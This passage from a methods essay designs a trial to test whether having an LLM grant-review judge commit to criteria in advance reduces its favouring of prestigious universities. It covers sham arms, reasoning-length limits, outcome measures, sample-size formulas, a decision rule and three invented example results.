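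The best precedent for a sham arm comes from programming. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, gave small models another chance at 40 programming tasks they had found hard. One arm received information about the models' errors. Another received a placebo with the same layout but without that information. The models passed the public tests on 10 tasks with the real information and on 12 with the placebo. İşcan had decided beforehand that the real information would get credit only if it beat both a baseline and the placebo, and it did not. (With so few tasks, this does not show that the two are equally good.)

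A sham can also be unfairly weak. İşcan's first placebo left out the programming task, so almost anything would have looked better by comparison. He corrected it after a pilot. The funder's sham arm must include the same funding call and screening instructions as the commitment arm. The sham should also be ordinary prose. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), a small model scored 59.1% on a knowledge test with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. A blank sham could therefore make a useless commitment look valuable by impairing the judge in the sham arm.

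Comparing the commitment with the sham can't separate the effect of having criteria from the effect of writing them in advance. A judge might resist the influence of the university's name equally well with criteria it wrote after reading the application. If the commitment beats the sham, the funder could add a fifth arm to test this.

### Matching the reasoning budgets

If one arm reasons for longer about the applications, any better result it gets may come from the extra reasoning. Asking the judge to keep to a limit will not prevent this. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) told a Qwen model about limits that ranged from 512 to 16,384 tokens, but its median reasoning length on graduate-level science questions rose only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens.

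The funder should instead have software stop the reasoning at the same point in every arm, say 4,000 tokens after the application appears, and then ask for a verdict. The funder should also repeat part of the trial with a higher limit. Carlon and colleagues found that models on a low-effort setting did better at an early cutoff, mostly because they had already finished, but models on a high-effort setting could do better if they had time to finish.

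Many current models reason before they write anything the user sees, so the funder has to turn that reasoning off in the arm that answers first. If the developer does not allow this, the first two arms are nearly the same and the funder can drop one.

### What to measure

The funder records five outcomes.

- Accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that are right, leaving out referrals.
- Cue-following is the share of applications that the judge advances with the famous university and rejects with the little-known one.
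- The deviation rate is the share of verdicts in the commitment arm that do not follow from the locked criteria and the judge's own scores. A program works this out.
- Abstention is the share of applications where the judge refers at least one version to a person.
- Cost is the number of tokens per review, plus the time people spend on referrals.

Some verdicts will change by chance. When Thorne and colleagues repeated their single-pass reviews, only about 14% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between versions of the proposals. The funder should therefore also count changes in the other direction, where the judge advances the little-known university and rejects the famous one. If the protocol reduces both kinds of change, it may only have made the judge more consistent.

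Abstention can make a useless protocol look effective. Suppose the commitment's only effect is that the judge refers a random half of the applications. Cue-following then falls from 30% to 15% of all applications, although the judge is as biased as ever. In this case, excluding the referrals corrects the error, because the judge still follows the cue in 30% of the applications it decides. But a real judge would not refer applications at random. It might refer the close ones, where the university matters most, and then the applications it decides in one arm are no longer comparable with those it decides in another.

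### How many applications the trial needs

The funder decides that halving cue-following, from 30% to 15%, would justify the trouble of using the protocol. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the formula for two separate groups:

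*n* per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.30 and *p*₂ = 0.15,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1275) / 0.0225 = 117.6

So each arm needs 118 applications. (A slightly different approximation in *Statistical primer* gives 121.)

That calculation assumes different applications in each arm. Here every arm screens the same ones, so an unusually tempting application affects them all. What matters is ψ, the share of applications where one arm follows the cue and the other does not. With *d* for the difference of 0.15, the usual formula, which also appears in a dental trial's protocol, *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, is

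*n* = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − *d*²))² / *d*²

| Applications where the two arms differ (ψ) | Applications needed |
| --- | --- |
| 36% | 124 |
| 25% | 85 |
| 20% | 68 |
| 15% | 50 |

At 36%, one arm's behavior doesn't help predict the other's, so pairing doesn't reduce the sample size needed. At 15%, the protocol prevents some cue-following and never causes any. The funder will not know ψ beforehand but can estimate it partway through. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* (Stark, Hesse and colleagues, 2022) shows how to adjust the sample size using the number of disagreements, without looking at which arm is doing better.

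The funder's trial needs more than 85 applications because the commitment has to beat both the sham and ordinary reasoning. With an 80% chance of passing each test, the chance of passing both could be as low as 64%. Raising the power of each test to 90%, as is common in such cases, increases the number needed to 113.

The other reason is that the judge writes one commitment for each funding call and uses it for all 20 applications. An unusually good commitment would improve 20 results at once, so those results are not independent. Naqvi and colleagues multiply the sample by a design effect:

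design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the number of cases in a group, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike those cases are. With 20 applications per call and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, which raises the required sample size from 113 to 221. The funder uses 300 in case ψ or the ICC is higher than it guessed.

Running each application several times would also help. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that on a test of 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable difference between two models is about 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over repeated runs. But repeating a case can add much less information than testing a new one. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), the design effect for 13 runs of each task reached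 12.4, so in the worst case those 13 runs gave about as much information as one.

All these numbers depend on the cue being strong. *Prestige over merit* (2025) found that revealing authors' identities to an LLM reviewer lowered its rejection rate by only 1.7 percentage points. If cue-following were that rare, a trial with separate groups would need about 2,700 applications per arm to detect that a protocol had halved it. A funder that finds such a weak effect in its pilot might reasonably decide to work on more urgent problems.

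### The decision rule

Before the trial starts, the funder sends someone outside the organization its analysis code and a written rule that it will adopt the protocol only if all five conditions hold.

1. Cue-following is lower with the commitment than with ordinary reasoning, and the 95% interval for the fall is entirely above zero.
2. The same is true when the funder compares the commitment with the sham.
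3. Abstention is at most 5 points higher than with the sham.
4. The 95% interval for accuracy rules out a loss of more than 5 points compared with ordinary reasoning.
5. The protocol uses at most 25% more tokens than ordinary reasoning.

If either of the first two conditions fails and the interval rules out a 15-point fall, the funder drops the protocol. In every other case, it fixes whatever went wrong and runs a new trial on new applications.

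The deviation rate helps to explain a result, but it is not part of the rule for deciding one. A judge can keep the rate low by writing vague criteria, and a high rate may mean that the program is catching bad verdicts.

### Three results and how to read them

The first two arms come out the same in each of the three invented results below. Only the commitment and the sham differ.

| Arm | Accuracy | Followed the cue | Changed the other way | Abstained | Deviated |
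| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer, then explain | 66% | 34% | 6% | 4% | n/a |
| Reason, then answer | 70% | 30% | 6% | 5% | n/a |
| Supportive result: commitment | 71% | 15% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Supportive result: sham | 70% | 29% | 6% | 6% | n/a |
| Unsupportive result: commitment | 71% | 16% | 5% | 6% | 3% |
| Unsupportive result: sham | 71% | 17% | 5% | 6% | n/a |
| Ambiguous result: commitment | 74% | 15% | 5% | 20% | 8% |
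| Ambiguous result: sham | 70% | 29% | 6% | 6% | n/a |

A review takes about 35,000 tokens with either the commitment or the sham, compared with 34,000 for ordinary reasoning. Because the applications are so long, this increase is proportionally small, and the protocol easily meets the cost condition. The whole trial takes 2,400 reviews and about 80 million tokens.

A reviewer might read the supportive result like this: "Cue-following is 15 points lower than with ordinary reasoning (interval 7 to 23). It is also 14 points lower than with the sham (interval 6 to 22), so extra text can't explain the fall. The rate of changes in the other direction hardly moved, so the judge hasn't just become steadier. Abstention rose by one point, and accuracy rose by one point (interval −4 to 6). All five conditions hold, so the funder should adopt the protocol."

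The same reviewer should add that the judge has not become noticeably better at spotting flaws. When it follows the cue, it is right about one version of an application and wrong about the other. With the commitment, it gives both versions the same verdict more often, but that verdict seems to be wrong about half the time. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, count a judge as robust only if it is correct on both versions, and by that standard the improvement is about half as large as it looks.

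In the unsupportive result, the commitment looks just as good against ordinary reasoning, with cue-following down from 30% to 16%. Without a sham arm, the funder would have adopted it. But the sham, writing about conference venues, works almost as well. The commitment's advantage over it is 1 point, with an interval from −4 to 6, which rules out the 15-point fall the funder was looking for. The low deviation rate doesn't change this conclusion, because a judge can give the famous university higher scores and then follow its criteria perfectly. The funder drops the protocol. If it wants to explain why writing about venues helped, it should test the explanation on new applications.

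In the ambiguous result, cue-following falls as much as in the supportive one, and accuracy is the highest in the table. But compared with the sham, abstention is 14 points higher and cue-following is 14 points lower, a difference of 42 applications in each case. The judge may be as biased as before but now refer to a person the 42 applications where it would have followed the cue. Or, if it would not have followed the cue in any of the extra referrals, the commitment may have halved the bias. The higher accuracy doesn't settle this, because a judge that skips hard cases will get more of the rest right.

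The third condition fails, so the funder runs another trial. Whenever the judge refers an application, the software records the referral and then prompts the judge for the verdict it would give if it had to choose. The funder also has the sham arm refer its least certain verdicts until its abstention rate also reaches 20%. If cue-following is then equally low in both arms, the funder can get the same benefit without any commitment by sending more applications to people.
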